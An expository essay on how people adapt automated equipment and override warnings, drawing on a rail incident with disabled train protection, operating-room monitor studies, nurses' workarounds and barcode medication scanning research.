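# How people adapt automated systems in practice, and why they ignore warnings

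## Why people adapt automated systems: the basic terms

People who work with automated equipment rarely use it exactly as its designers intended. They change its settings, skip steps, silence alarms and invent their own procedures. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have described this behaviour in power plants, cockpits and hospitals since at least the early 1980s, and it now also occurs among programmers who work with AI agents. Most of these adaptations keep the work going, but some disable a protection that somebody needs later, as happened on a British steam train in 2015.

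The train was a charter service from Bristol to Southend, hauled by Tangmere, a locomotive built in 1947. Restorers had fitted Tangmere with two modern safety systems. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn when the train approaches certain speed restrictions or a signal that requires it to slow or stop. The driver must press a button within 2.7 seconds, or the brakes come on. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast.

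*Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes how a train crew cancelled an automatic brake application. A horn sounded for a temporary speed restriction, and the driver took 4.1 seconds to respond, so the Automatic Warning System (AWS) applied the brakes. The rules required him to stop the train and call the signaller. Instead he indicated to the fireman that the brakes had applied, and the fireman opened a valve that cancels AWS braking. The brakes released about 12 seconds after they had come on. During those 12 seconds the train was approaching a yellow signal, which meant that the next one was red. The driver was busy with the brakes and did not see the yellow signal. When the horn sounded for it, he pressed the button to acknowledge the warning within half a second, but he believed that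 he had received only one warning, the one for the speed restriction.

The open valve had also cut TPWS off from the brakes. TPWS detected that the train was approaching the red signal too fast, but its brake command had no effect. The driver braked when he saw the red light, and the train stopped 550 metres beyond it, across a junction. A passenger train from Swansea had gone through the junction less than a minute before. Nobody was hurt. RAIB calculated that a working TPWS would have stopped the train past the signal but clear of the line the Swansea train had used.

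The driver knew the rule and had answered questions on it correctly in his last test. But he expected a stop to delay other trains, because a steam train takes a long time to get moving again. Neither he nor the fireman fully understood that the valve also disabled TPWS. Other crews had used it too. Data survived from three earlier days of main-line running, and on two of them crews had cancelled AWS braking the same way. Those days were not a random sample, so they can't be used to calculate a rate, and witnesses' estimates ranged from virtually every journey to two or three times in several years. RAIB still concluded that the practice had almost certainly become accepted among some of Tangmere's crews.

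A case like this raises the questions of how people change automated equipment (system tailoring) or their own way of working (task tailoring) to get the job done, and why people who know what a warning means carry on regardless. Part of the answer to the second question is what the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, in which more time spent checking leaves less time for doing the work.

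### Work as imagined and work as done

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines work-as-imagined as the stated or unstated assumptions people hold about how they and others should do a job. Work-as-done is how somebody actually does it, on one occasion or as a habit. Designers and rule-writers have to rely on work-as-imagined because they plan for equipment that does not exist yet or situations that have not arisen.

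Tangmere's horn is a good example. The railway standard required it to sound at 90 to 95 decibels one metre from the unit and to be audible to the driver in all driving conditions. RAIB measured background noise of up to 91 decibels in the cab of another steam locomotive, and the industry's own design guide recommends that an alarm exceed the background by at least 15 to 25 decibels. The engineer who checked the installation in 2003 noted that the horn was not loud enough for some driving conditions and that the cab therefore also had a flashing light. He passed it as compliant, and later explained that he lacked the evidence to fail it because nobody had yet tested the system with the locomotive in steam. On the day of the incident, the driver had his head out of the side window because exhaust and condensation were blocking his view ahead, so he was badly placed to hear the horn or see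 the light.

Hollnagel and Dekker hold that a gap of this kind never closes entirely, because work is too complex, imagination is too limited, and organisations tend to study what went wrong and neglect what went well. They argue that people make up the difference by adjusting what they do, that systems mostly function because of these adjustments, and that trying to eliminate them makes matters worse. Their argument is theoretical, and they offer no measurements. Tangmere's crews also show that an adjustment can remove protection, which is consistent with Hollnagel and Dekker's view that organisations should keep such variation within acceptable limits.

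The people who adapt a system are often the ones held responsible for the result. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, studied nurses on six wards in two Australian hospitals, with observations on 91 shifts. Both hospitals used software that flagged overdue medicines. At one, the flag appeared beside the patient's name on the ward list, and a staffing book showed which nurse had that patient. Nurses there took the flag as a sign of personal failure and worried that colleagues would think them lazy or unable to cope. The researchers recorded nurses marking late medicines as "delayed", which removed the flag even though the patient still hadn't received the medicine. At the other hospital, a nurse saw the flag only after opening the patient's record, and a team shared the work. Nurses there generally treated the flag as a reminder. The hospitals also used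 different software, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of individual responsibility, although the nurses' own explanations suggest that it mattered.

Staff can also face conflicting responsibilities. When a prescription had expired and no doctor was available, nurses could give the medicine and risk a reprimand, or withhold it and risk harm to the patient. Some suspected that managers relied on them to break policy and would disown them afterwards. One temporary nurse, left in charge of a ward's keys against hospital policy, expected to be "hung out to dry" after any incident.

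### What automation leaves to people

The psychologist Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make people's remaining work harder, even though it leaves them less to do. A designer who thinks of operators as unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping operators do them.

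The operator also has to watch the automation, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than he does. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. When the automation fails, the operator must take over with skills that have faded from disuse. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no such preparation, and something is probably already wrong with the plant, so he needs more skill than usual.

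Operators do not always accept this arrangement. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connected this with the value people place on their skill. In her account, operators who keep in practice know they can take over, while only monitoring is a very boring job that still carries a lot of responsibility.

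Her short paper argues from other people's studies, mostly of industrial plants and cockpits, and some of their results favored automation. In two results she cited, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She took this to suggest that automated help is most useful when the workload is high.

Earl Wiener, who studied cockpits, coined the term clumsy automation in 1989 for systems that save effort in quiet periods and add effort in busy or critical ones. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, illustrate it with the flight management computer, which flies an airliner according to instructions that the pilots type in. Typing them may take many keystrokes across several display pages, which matters little when there is time to spare. But during a descent into busy airspace, air traffic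 controllers change their instructions often, and each change can mean more typing when the pilots have the least time for it. The computer also offered at least five ways to change altitude, so pilots had to remember how each one worked and keep track of which was active. When the pace rose, they tended to drop the more complex modes and fly the aircraft more directly, which they called "escaping" from the computer.

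A measurement of average workload could miss this, because the average may fall while the peaks get worse. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, explain why the extra work bunches together. When there is more trouble in the process, people have more to monitor, find out and tell one another, and the effort that using the computer takes comes on top of that. They also found that crews usually coped. Airlines and pilots had developed their own recipes and limits on which features to use, and some of the people they interviewed thought the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off. The aircraft in these studies are now decades old, and much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers, but the reasoning applies wherever using a tool takes the most attention when the job does too.

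### Warnings, overrides and false alarms

A warning is any signal meant to make a person stop, check or decide. It is usually called an alarm when it comes from monitored equipment, such as a gas detector or a heart monitor, and an alert when it comes from software that advises on decisions, such as a prescribing system. An AI agent issues a permission prompt when it asks its user for approval before acting. An override means continuing with an action after a warning to stop or check. When Tangmere's driver pressed the AWS button, he was responding properly to the horn, not overriding it. The override came when he and the fireman cancelled the braking and kept going.

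A warning system can fail by sounding when there is no danger, which is a false alarm, or by not sounding when there is danger, which is a missed alarm. Making a detector more sensitive generally reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. A warning that sounds but that nobody notices is a separate problem, since the equipment has worked.

False alarms can lead people to silence an alarm, so that they don't hear it when the danger is real. In 2010 an explosion sank the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico. PBS reported that one witness, the rig's chief electrician, testified that its fire and gas alarm system had been set to "inhibited" for a year beforehand because of false alarms.

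A warning can also be accurate but useless to the person who receives it. Tangmere's horn was set off by an 85 mph speed restriction, but the train was limited to 75 mph and was doing 59. The horn was correct, but all the driver had to do in response was press a button. He pressed it late, so he was dealing with the brakes when the next, more important warning came.

### Workarounds, errors, sabotage and violations

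A workaround is an unofficial way of reaching a work goal when the intended way is blocked, slow or unhelpful. Only 17 of the 58 studies reviewed in *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) defined the term. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) offers one of the broadest definitions, covering any goal-driven change people make to a way of working to get past an obstacle. In one of its examples, the software in insurance call centres did not show a price until the agent had filled in every field about the customer, so agents typed in dummy data.

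Workarounds are deliberate, unlike errors. Tangmere's driver pressed the button late by mistake, which was an error, but he meant the fireman to open the valve, which was a workaround. Sabotage is also deliberate, but its goal is to do damage rather than to get the job done. Self-serving acts are harder to classify. Alter's definition of a workaround includes acts that serve personal goals, and even some that are fraudulent. Under the narrower definition used here, a technician who records his own mistake as the customer's has not used a workaround, because the false entry does not help get the work done.

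Rule violations overlap with workarounds. Tangmere's crew plainly broke a rule, but pilots who fall back on a simpler autopilot mode need not break any. On the container ship Dali, which brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in 2024, the crew was using a flushing pump to supply fuel to two generators. The pump could not restart by itself after a power cut, and Good Morning America reported that it therefore did not meet the requirements of the ship's classification society, which sets technical standards for ships. The ship lost power, the pump stopped, and a second blackout followed. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, listed the pump as a safety concern but found that it had not caused the first blackout.

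*Nurses' perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice* says that, from a regulator's point of view, a workaround is basically non-compliance. That seems right for the valve on Tangmere, but it is less satisfactory for a workaround that Debono and colleagues saw nurses use many times. Policy required nurses to wheel a computer trolley to the bedside to check the patient and the medicine against the electronic record. When a patient had a drug-resistant infection, nurses often left the trolley outside the room. One explained that you have to weigh the risk of spreading the infection against the risk of skipping the checks.

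These nurses broke a safety rule to protect other patients, knowing this made a medication error more likely. To try to compensate, some memorised the record or wrote the details on paper. Others took a printout into the room and threw it away there, or had a colleague stand at the door and read the record aloud. The study did not count infections or medication errors, so it does not show whether patients were safer overall. Having a colleague read from the live record preserves far more of the check than relying on memory, but the policy treats both as the same violation.

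## Reconfiguring the system and changing the task: the operating-room study

The nurses who left their computer trolley outside an infectious patient's room changed their own routine. Staff can instead rearrange the equipment to keep their routine the same. Richard Cook and David Woods, researchers at Ohio State University, watched anaesthetists get used to a new computerized monitor for heart surgery. They called the first kind of change task tailoring and the second system tailoring.

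Cook presented the study to the Human Factors Society in October 1990. Weltner described the talk to fellow anaesthetists in *“Human Factors” Improve Safety* (1991), as evidence that the makers of such systems needed more expertise in how people use them. Cook, Woods and two colleagues then published a short paper in NASA's *Fourth Annual Workshop on Space Operations Applications and Research (SOAR '90)* (1991), where they mentioned that a space station might one day carry similar devices. Cook and Woods gave a longer account in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room* (1996).

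### The monitor and the method

During heart surgery, an anaesthetist watches the patient's heart rate and blood pressure and gives drugs to keep both at suitable levels. In most of the procedures that Cook and Woods studied, a heart-lung machine did the work of the heart and lungs for part of the operation. One of the busiest and most critical periods comes when the patient goes off the machine and the heart has to take over again.

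The anaesthetists had previously used several separate monitors, each with its own fixed controls and display. One device monitored blood pressure, for example, and another monitored cardiac output, the amount of blood the heart pumps each minute. The new monitor combined these readings on one colour screen, with several windows and a line of menus at the bottom. It detected the sensor modules that staff plugged in, arranged the readings on the screen, calculated further values from them and recorded trends. Users could change the order and colour of the readings. Nearly all the major manufacturers had developed similar monitors.

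The researchers recorded at least two operations a week for several months, starting on the first day of use. A physician observed the operations and noted what the anaesthetists did. Randell (2003) reports in *User customisation of medical devices* that the observers also attended the training sessions before the installation and sometimes interviewed anaesthetists informally. They watched 25 procedures and made detailed records of 22.

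They analysed the records by process tracing, which means reconstructing the order of events and actions in real work to infer what people were paying attention to and trying to achieve. The researchers looked at who used the monitor, how they used it and what was happening in the operation at the time. The timing matters because a setup procedure that is trivial when the room is quiet can be a serious nuisance while a patient is arriving. Starting on the first day also helped, because once people are used to a device, it is hard to tell which parts of their job exist only because of it.

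### Extra work at the busiest moments

The new monitor was more complicated to set up than the old ones. In the NASA paper, Cook and colleagues reported that staff had to go through at least seven major menu branches and press between 20 and 60 keys. They did this as the patient entered the operating room, when the anaesthetist was already very busy, so technicians took the job over. But the monitor sometimes crashed mid-operation, and then somebody had to repeat the whole setup during a critical period.

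Once the monitor was running, its standard display did not suit the work. It showed each waveform in a separate narrow strip, without a scale, so that many could fit on the screen without overlapping. This made the blood pressure traces less informative. The monitor also displayed blood pressure as numbers with three significant digits, but these were averages. When the pressure changed quickly, the waveform changed at once, but the numbers lagged by 20 to 30 seconds. Quick changes are fairly common in heart surgery, and anaesthetists relied on the waveforms to catch them.

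The monitor did have a better view, a window that plotted the blood pressures on a graph with a fixed scale. Every user called it up immediately and worked to keep it on the screen throughout the operation. According to Randell's summary of the 1996 paper, bringing up the window took 16 to 30 menu selections in three different parts of the menu structure.

Whenever an anaesthetist opened the separate window for measuring cardiac output, the monitor automatically removed the pressure graph and put the narrow strips back. Anaesthetists need both kinds of information at critical periods. With the old equipment they could look from one monitor to the other, but now they had to switch between windows. Early in the study, they often left the cardiac output window open long after anyone needed it. Later, when they understood that one window displaced the other, they learned to switch back. Each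 cardiac output reading also took considerably longer than with the old device.

Cook and Woods concluded that the new mental and physical work tended to fall at times of high demand, which made the monitor an example of clumsy automation. The crashes were ordinary malfunctions, but most of the other problems arose while the monitor was working as its designers had intended. Woods made a similar point to The Lantern, Ohio State's student newspaper, about the errors that such devices make more likely. He said that the problem was "not a breakdown in the engineering of the device".

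### The definitions of system and task tailoring

In the NASA paper, Cook and colleagues define system tailoring as "the configuration or modification of the new device and related devices" to support users' cognitive tasks, such as noticing a fall in blood pressure and judging how serious it is. They define task tailoring as "the modification or alteration of user activities to accommodate new devices". Users tailor their tasks to maintain the functions that the work depends on.

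In *Behind Human Error*, Woods and colleagues add a purpose to each definition. People tailor a system by adapting the device and the setting where they use it, so that they can keep their existing strategies. They tailor a task by adapting their strategies, especially how they think through the job, to constraints the technology imposes.

At Ohio State, most of the early system tailoring tried to make the new monitor resemble the old equipment. Cook and colleagues thought this sensible, because the anaesthetists had highly refined ways of reading the old displays and a familiar layout let them keep using those skills. Some of the tailoring was orthodox: it used options the designers had provided, as when a user reorders the traces on a monitor or a programmer changes the settings of an AI agent. Unorthodox tailoring uses a device in ways its designers did not anticipate.

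People turned to task tailoring when system tailoring was limited or did not work. No arrangement of the screen would keep the pressure graph visible during a cardiac output measurement, so the anaesthetists had to add window-switching to their duties. Cook and colleagues also suggested that, because measuring cardiac output had become slower and hid the pressure graph, anaesthetists had an incentive to measure it less often and to manage patients in ways that depended on it less. They raised this only as a possibility and gave no count of measurements to confirm it. If it did happen, the monitor would have changed which medical information anaesthetists used as well as how they obtained it.

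The adaptations also take effort at different times. Finding a good screen layout takes effort, but reusing it takes little if the device can save it and somebody on the staff still knows how to set it up. Cook and colleagues observed that such arrangements become standard procedure, and people keep following them without remembering the reason. An added task, by contrast, has to be repeated in every operation. Anaesthetists became quicker at managing the windows, but they still had to do it, mostly when they were busiest.

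The line between system tailoring and task tailoring is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Anaesthetists often fill syringes well before an operation so that the drugs are ready when they need them. Cook and colleagues call this system tailoring, presumably because it prepares the workplace in advance. But it also changes when somebody does a job, which most people would call a change to the task. Setting up the monitor also involved both kinds of change, since choosing the layout was system tailoring and handing the job to technicians changed the division of work. For many adaptations, it is more useful to ask which part changes the equipment and which part changes the routine than to put the whole adaptation under one heading.

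### How people coped

Woods and colleagues describe several strategies that they and others had seen people use to cope with badly designed technology. They drew on studies of cockpits and other workplaces as well as operating rooms, so not all of the strategies were seen with the heart monitor.

#### Moving device work to quiet periods

People who expect to be busy later can prepare the device beforehand. According to Randell's summary of the 1996 paper, users brought up the pressure graph while starting the system in the morning, so they had less to do during an operation. Woods and colleagues add that people may also have to learn when to clear unwanted windows, perhaps with the help of a reminder, so that the screen is not cluttered in an emergency.

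*Users as designers* (Obradovich and Woods, 1996) gives a clear example from a different device, a computerized pump that pregnant women used at home to take terbutaline, a drug against premature labour. The women were meant to replace the syringe when it ran out. Nurses told them to replace it at the same time every day instead, because otherwise it might run out at night, and the change was difficult even for somebody who was fully awake.

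The daily syringe change is task tailoring, since the patient's schedule changed and the pump stayed the same. Preparing the heart monitor in the morning is both task tailoring and system tailoring, since the staff changed the timing of their work and used that time to reconfigure the device.

#### Fixing a flexible display in one layout

The designers of the heart monitor had made its display flexible. In a clear example of system tailoring, the anaesthetists spent much of their effort trying to keep each reading in the same place, as it had been on the old monitors.

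In the usual heart operation, with three blood pressures and cardiac output connected, the layout worked by luck. The pressure graph covered only the four strips for those readings. But for some lung operations, staff monitored only one blood pressure. The monitor then moved other readings, including the patient's blood oxygen and the carbon dioxide in the breath, up into the space below that pressure, where the graph covered them.

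Anaesthetists and technicians tried to solve this by using the monitor's menus to give the other readings a higher priority than blood pressure. These readings then appeared above the graph, where everybody could see them. But the change also separated the blood pressure from the electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. Anaesthetists and surgeons were used to seeing these two related traces together and in their usual places, so the staff abandoned the arrangement.

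The technicians then found a cleverer solution. The monitor reserved a strip of the screen for every blood pressure module plugged into it, even if the module was not connected to the patient. The technicians plugged in sham modules to create empty strips under the real blood pressure trace. The graph covered these strips and left the other readings visible below.

Changing the priorities was orthodox system tailoring, since the designers had supplied a menu for it. Using the sham modules was unorthodox, but it interfered less with how people read the screen. Whether designers foresaw an adaptation is therefore a poor guide to how well it works.

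#### Keeping to a few menu routes

Users can get lost in many ways in a device with many menus. Woods and colleagues found that individuals and groups stuck to a small number of routes through the menus. Similarly, pilots tended to stay proficient in only some modes of the flight management computer, and they could not always apply in flight what they had learned about the others in training.

Woods and colleagues mapped about half of the heart monitor's menu structure and highlighted the options on that map that physicians used during heart surgery in the first three months. They don't give the percentage of options used, but they say that system tailoring frequently leaves people using only a small portion of what a device can do, and they regard this map as typical. They explain that users "throw away functionality to achieve simplicity of use".

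That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the map. Some options may have been meant for other kinds of surgery, or for rare events that did not occur in those three months. People also tend to use less of a device when it is new to them, and may explore it further later. The map is good evidence of what physicians needed to get through ordinary heart operations, but weaker evidence about whether the designers should have removed everything else.

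Keeping to a familiar route is task tailoring, because the other options remain and only the user's habits have changed. It moves towards system tailoring when a group writes the route down. Obradovich and Woods's nurses wrote their own guide to the terbutaline pump because patients had trouble with the manufacturer's manual. Randell, who observed three intensive care units in Scotland, saw nurses do much the same for themselves. One unit's education coordinator watched a demonstration of a new ventilator, typed up the steps and used them to train the nurses. She had not looked at the manual, and told Randell that "manuals are a nightmare". Randell counts manuals as part of the system, so by her definition rewriting one changes the system even if the machine stays the same.

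#### Escaping to simpler modes

The pilots who "escaped" from the flight computer were tailoring their task, since they changed their strategy and left the device as it was. Woods and colleagues also saw people stop sharing a job with a machine because instructing it had become too much work. These people were tailoring their task too, by doing the whole job themselves.

In the operating room, anaesthetists kept some older monitors, which were easy to set up. They used them for the ECG, blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide while first connecting the patient, and also later in the operation. Cook and colleagues classify this as system tailoring because it preserved parts of the old system inside the new one. Turning to a simple monitor while the complicated one is still being set up is also a change of strategy, a kind of escape that is possible only if somebody has kept the simpler equipment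 in the room.

The anaesthetists came to trust the new monitor more over time and began to connect some of its sensors earlier, including the one for blood oxygen. But they kept relying on the old ECG for as long as the researchers watched them. This weakens the idea that the adaptations were only a passing stage of learning, although the study lasted several months and doesn't show what the same people did a year or two later.

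#### Tricking the automation

People sometimes get a machine to do what they want by giving it false information. The sham modules are an example from the heart monitor. Woods and colleagues also mention people who tricked automation to silence nuisance alarms, which interrupt without giving the user useful information. For this they cite a 1987 study by Roth and colleagues, not the operating-room work. Woods and colleagues think people do this to keep control of the technology and make it serve their own goals.

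Randell describes a trick of this kind. One of the Scottish units had portable monitors for moving patients between wards. During one transfer, the monitor switched off even though its battery was charged. The ward manager looked up the error message and found that staff had to replace the battery after its fiftieth use, whatever its condition. Nobody had time to count the uses. The nurses discovered that taking the battery out and putting it back reset the monitor, so they could carry on with the transfer.

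Tricks like this are system tailoring, since they change the state of the device so that people can continue as before. A nurse who leaves an alarm sounding and learns to ignore it has adapted the task and left the device unchanged. Either kind of tailoring can therefore make an alarm ineffective, but someone inspecting the device would see only the system tailoring.

### What the adaptations gave up

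The heart monitor was sold mainly on combining all the data in one place and letting users arrange it as they liked. The anaesthetists gave up much of both by keeping separate monitors in the room and fixing the new monitor's display in one layout. Woods and colleagues concluded that this setup neutralized many of the new system's supposed advantages, in particular the ability to handle data in more ways.

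A defender of the monitor could reply that its flexibility had worked as intended. The scaled pressure graph was not part of the standard display, and the anaesthetists could use it only because the designers had included it as an option. On this view, a flexible device is one that each group of users can set up once to suit themselves and then leave alone.

This is partly right, but it does not fit everything the researchers saw. Staff could not set up the monitor just once, because the graph disappeared with every cardiac output measurement and they had to start again after a crash. The useful layout also worked only because the graph happened to match the strips behind it, and it failed when the number of blood pressures changed. A monitor with a good fixed layout for heart surgery would have given the anaesthetists most of what they wanted without the work. Flexibility would still have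 been useful to a hospital that wanted a different layout, if staff could save that layout and it stayed in place.

The NASA paper doesn't show that the old monitors were better overall. It doesn't compare these operating rooms with ones that kept the old equipment, or count errors before and after the change. The new monitor may also have had benefits, such as its record of trends, that a study of problems and adaptations would probably miss. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that an advertised feature is not a benefit until people can use it during their work, and that the effort of making a device usable should be counted among its disadvantages.

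### How far one monitor can be a guide to others

A close study of one device can establish that a problem exists and explain how it comes about. Some of the findings are about the monitor's design, such as one window removing another. This will happen in any hospital that runs the same software, so no larger sample is needed to confirm it. The anaesthetists' responses, however, might have been different or minimal in a hospital with more technicians, better training or less demanding operations. Nobody can estimate how common each adaptation is elsewhere from 22 detailed records at one university hospital.

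The study also can't show whether the monitor made surgery more dangerous. The Lantern reported that no patients were harmed in the heart monitor study or the terbutaline pump study. That is somewhat reassuring, but serious harm in surgery is rare enough that a few dozen operations could easily pass without any, even if the risk had risen.

AHRQ's *Adapting to new technologies in the operating room* (2015), a short summary by the US health research agency, acknowledges that the paper covers a single example but says that its discussion applies to most new technology. One monitor is not enough to support that claim. Studies of other devices support it better, although some are by the same researchers.

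Obradovich and Woods interviewed nurses about the terbutaline pump and tested how it behaved under different conditions. They found complicated, arbitrary command sequences, several easily confused modes, ambiguous alarms and poor feedback about what the pump was doing. The pump was smaller than the heart monitor, and patients used it at home, but its users also had to adapt to protect themselves from its design.

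Their adaptations did not necessarily succeed. Woods and colleagues describe another investigation by Cook and others, of a device that controlled the flow of drugs for blood pressure and heart rate during heart surgery. The device counted drops in a small chamber and adjusted the flow to match a target. An anaesthetist might have as many as six of these controllers ready, each with three buttons and a small display. Most of the alarms came as the patient was coming off the heart-lung machine, when the anaesthetist had the least time to deal with them. The same fault could produce several different messages, and after a series of alarms it was very hard to tell whether any of the drug had gone in.

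The physicians knew that they could easily set the controllers up wrongly, but their precautions against this were largely ineffective. In a series of incidents, a controller delivered a drug when it was supposed to be off. The physicians saw the patient's condition change but did not realise that the controller was the cause. Their medical skill in treating these changes with other therapies, rather than their attempts to adapt to the device, kept every patient from harm.

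Randell's study is the most useful check on the Ohio State findings, because she worked at the University of Glasgow and had not set out to look for adaptations. She spent eight weeks in one intensive care unit and two weeks in each of two others, working the nurses' shifts of about 12 hours and recording whatever she could. She repeatedly recorded changes to devices, and considered some of them very similar to those Cook, Woods and Obradovich had described. Like the earlier researchers, she describes cases in detail but gives no rates, so her study makes it more likely that such adaptations are widespread but doesn't show how often they occur.

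She also saw a group of staff decide on an adaptation. One unit had a haemofiltration machine, which filters the blood of patients whose kidneys are not working. The machine could also deliver heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, but nurses could not change the rate once it had started. The nurses responsible for buying the machine and training others to use it discussed the options and decided to give the heparin through a separate syringe driver, a small pump whose rate they could adjust. This was system tailoring, because they added a device to keep controlling the dose as they thought best.

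The arrangement worked for several months. Then one patient received all the heparin in the syringe at once, probably because the syringe had come out of its holder and the low pressure in the line had sucked it empty. The patient suffered no ill effects. The manufacturer told the nurses that they should have used the machine's own heparin function. Woods and colleagues would call the nurses' arrangement brittle because it worked until something unusual happened.

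The nurses still did not want to lose control of the rate. They moved the heparin to a stronger type of pump, which could cope with the pressure but needed more of the drug, and they still did not use the machine's own function. They told Randell that they had to "balance risks".

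## Workarounds in routine work: barcode scanning and driver-attention reminders

The nurses who gave heparin through a separate pump discussed the change before they made it, but workarounds often start with less thought. When the intended way of doing a job is blocked or slow, somebody finds another way. If it works, that person does it again and colleagues copy it. This is easiest to see with checks that people meet many times a day, such as the barcode scan before a dose of medicine or the attention reminder in a car that steers itself.

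### Barcode checks on hospital wards

Hospitals introduced barcode systems to catch mistakes just before a patient receives a medicine. A nurse scans a barcode on the medicine and another on the patient's wristband. Software checks them against the patient's electronic record to confirm that the patient, drug, dose, route (such as by mouth or injection) and time are correct. If something doesn't match, the software alerts the nurse.

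Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff at five American hospitals used barcode scanning when giving medicines between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medicines, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, helped one hospital list the ways its process could fail, and analysed a month of computer logs from four hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the wristband. In one, they did the steps in the wrong order, for example by recording a medicine as given before the patient had swallowed it. In the other seven, they changed or added a step. Some carried several patients' scanned medicines together, scanned one packet twice instead of scanning two packets, or muted the alarm so that it wouldn't disturb patients.

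The researchers traced these workarounds to 31 causes, many of them mundane. Batteries went flat, wireless coverage had gaps, and some carts were too big for the patients' rooms. A pharmacy might send two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only the barcode of a 40 mg tablet. Some medicines would not scan because a label reminding staff to scan the barcode had been stuck over it. At one group of hospitals, staff who had experienced flat batteries began charging them continually, which made the batteries fail sooner, and the hospitals had to replace them all.

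In the logs, nurses went ahead without a confirming scan of the medicine for 10.3% of about 308,000 doses, and without one of the patient's wristband on 4.2% of about 142,000 occasions. The software prompted them for a reason for each override. Nurses blamed a missing or unreadable wristband for 3,631 of the 6,035 patient overrides that the researchers could classify. For more than three-quarters of the medicine overrides, they said only that the barcode would not scan. They attributed only 47 overrides of either kind to scanning being slower or harder than the alternatives, although Koppel and colleagues linked that cause to 14 of the 15 types of workaround. Nurses may have preferred to record a reason that nobody would question.

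### From an unreadable wristband to a lost check

Suppose a patient has chewed a wristband and the scanner can't read it. Replacing the wristband takes time, and the medicine is due now. The nurse can override the check and record why, but Koppel and colleagues found that staff also copied patients' barcodes and stuck the copies on doorjambs, carts, clipboards and the scanner itself. Some nurses wore copies on belt rings, or several at once around a sleeve. Copying barcodes this way is a form of system tailoring.

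The software accepts a copied barcode, and the nurse usually does have the right patient, so the workaround succeeds. The nurse learns very little from this, because the check would rarely have found anything. In a later year at the four hospitals with logs, nearly four in every 1,000 scans produced an alert that apparently led somebody to change the medicine or the patient. There were 23,828 of these alerts, so the system was catching a lot of mistakes, but one nurse could easily bypass it a hundred times without seeing any consequence.

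Once a copied barcode is on a doorjamb, anyone who enters the room can use it, including people who never had trouble with the wristband. The researchers did not follow a workaround from one nurse to the next, so the spread between nurses is partly inference. They did find similar workarounds at several hospitals, and staff committees discussed them routinely. They also thought some workarounds might have become accepted as best practice, in which case their study would have missed them.

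When a nurse scans a copy of a patient's barcode instead of the wristband, the software still checks the medicine against that patient's record, so it can catch a drug or dose that nobody ordered for them. But nothing links the copy to the person in the bed. If two patients have changed rooms, or the nurse picks the wrong barcode from a sleeve, the software will approve a medicine meant for somebody else. The log shows when a nurse overrides the wristband scan, but a scan of a copy looks like a normal check, so the 4.2% figure doesn't include it.

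Koppel and colleagues did not measure errors or harm, so they can't say how often the workarounds led to patients receiving the wrong medicine. They list what could go wrong with each workaround but did not try to rank the workarounds by danger.

### Side effects of bar coding

*Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding* (Patterson, Cook and Render, 2002) had described some of these problems several years earlier, in a barcode system that the US Veterans Health Administration developed for its hospitals. One observer watched seven nurses for 21 hours at one hospital before the system arrived, and 26 nurses for 60 hours at three hospitals afterwards.

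Nurses could not override a mismatch alert in this system, but they could type in a number instead of scanning a barcode. Every nurse typed at least one patient's number. They all believed that typing seven digits was quicker than wheeling a large cart into the room to scan a wristband, and most also tried not to wake sleeping patients. Several said they also avoided scanning because patients tended to interrupt them with requests when they came in, and they wanted to concentrate on preparing the medicines so that they would notice mistakes in the orders.

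The design made this more likely because nurses had to scan when they were busiest, which is another example of clumsy automation. Patterson and colleagues suggested letting nurses scan the wristband after preparing the medicines, which would keep the check and remove the interruption.

Other side effects came from the software's inflexibility. In one case, a doctor urgently ordered two medicines for a new patient with chest pain. The barcode software did not display them until a pharmacist had verified the order. The nurse had expected the order and found it in a different program, so he took one of the medicines from another patient's drawer and gave it straight away. He couldn't record the dose until several hours later, and the software logged the time of the scan as the time he gave it. Correcting the time would have taken a long and confusing series of steps, and he left it as it was.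 A nurse on the next shift could have delayed a dose because of the false time.

The system also led doctors to check medication orders less often. All seven residents (doctors in specialist training) in a focus group said they didn't systematically look at a patient's medication orders in the barcode system unless somebody asked a question, because it took too long. They estimated that they had reviewed each patient's orders about three times a week when they used paper records at another hospital. The researchers were looking specifically for the barcode system's harmful side effects, so their study doesn't show whether the system did more harm than good. They thought better design, policies and training could reduce all of the problems they found.

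### Scanning in more recent studies

A later Dutch study found more workarounds than either of these two older studies would suggest, even though hospitals had had years to improve their equipment. Van der Veen and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, used data collected in four hospitals between 2014 and 2016 by disguised observation, in which the people observed don't know the observer's real purpose. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (2025), a systematic review, the observations covered 5,793 doses given by 272 nurses, and 62.7% of the doses involved at least one workaround.

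That figure is not directly comparable with the 10.3% from the American logs, because a log records only the overrides that nurses declare, while an observer can also see a nurse scan a copied barcode or scan out of order. The Dutch researchers defined workarounds as informal, temporary ways of handling exceptions to normal procedure, but workarounds that occur in most doses are hard to call exceptional.

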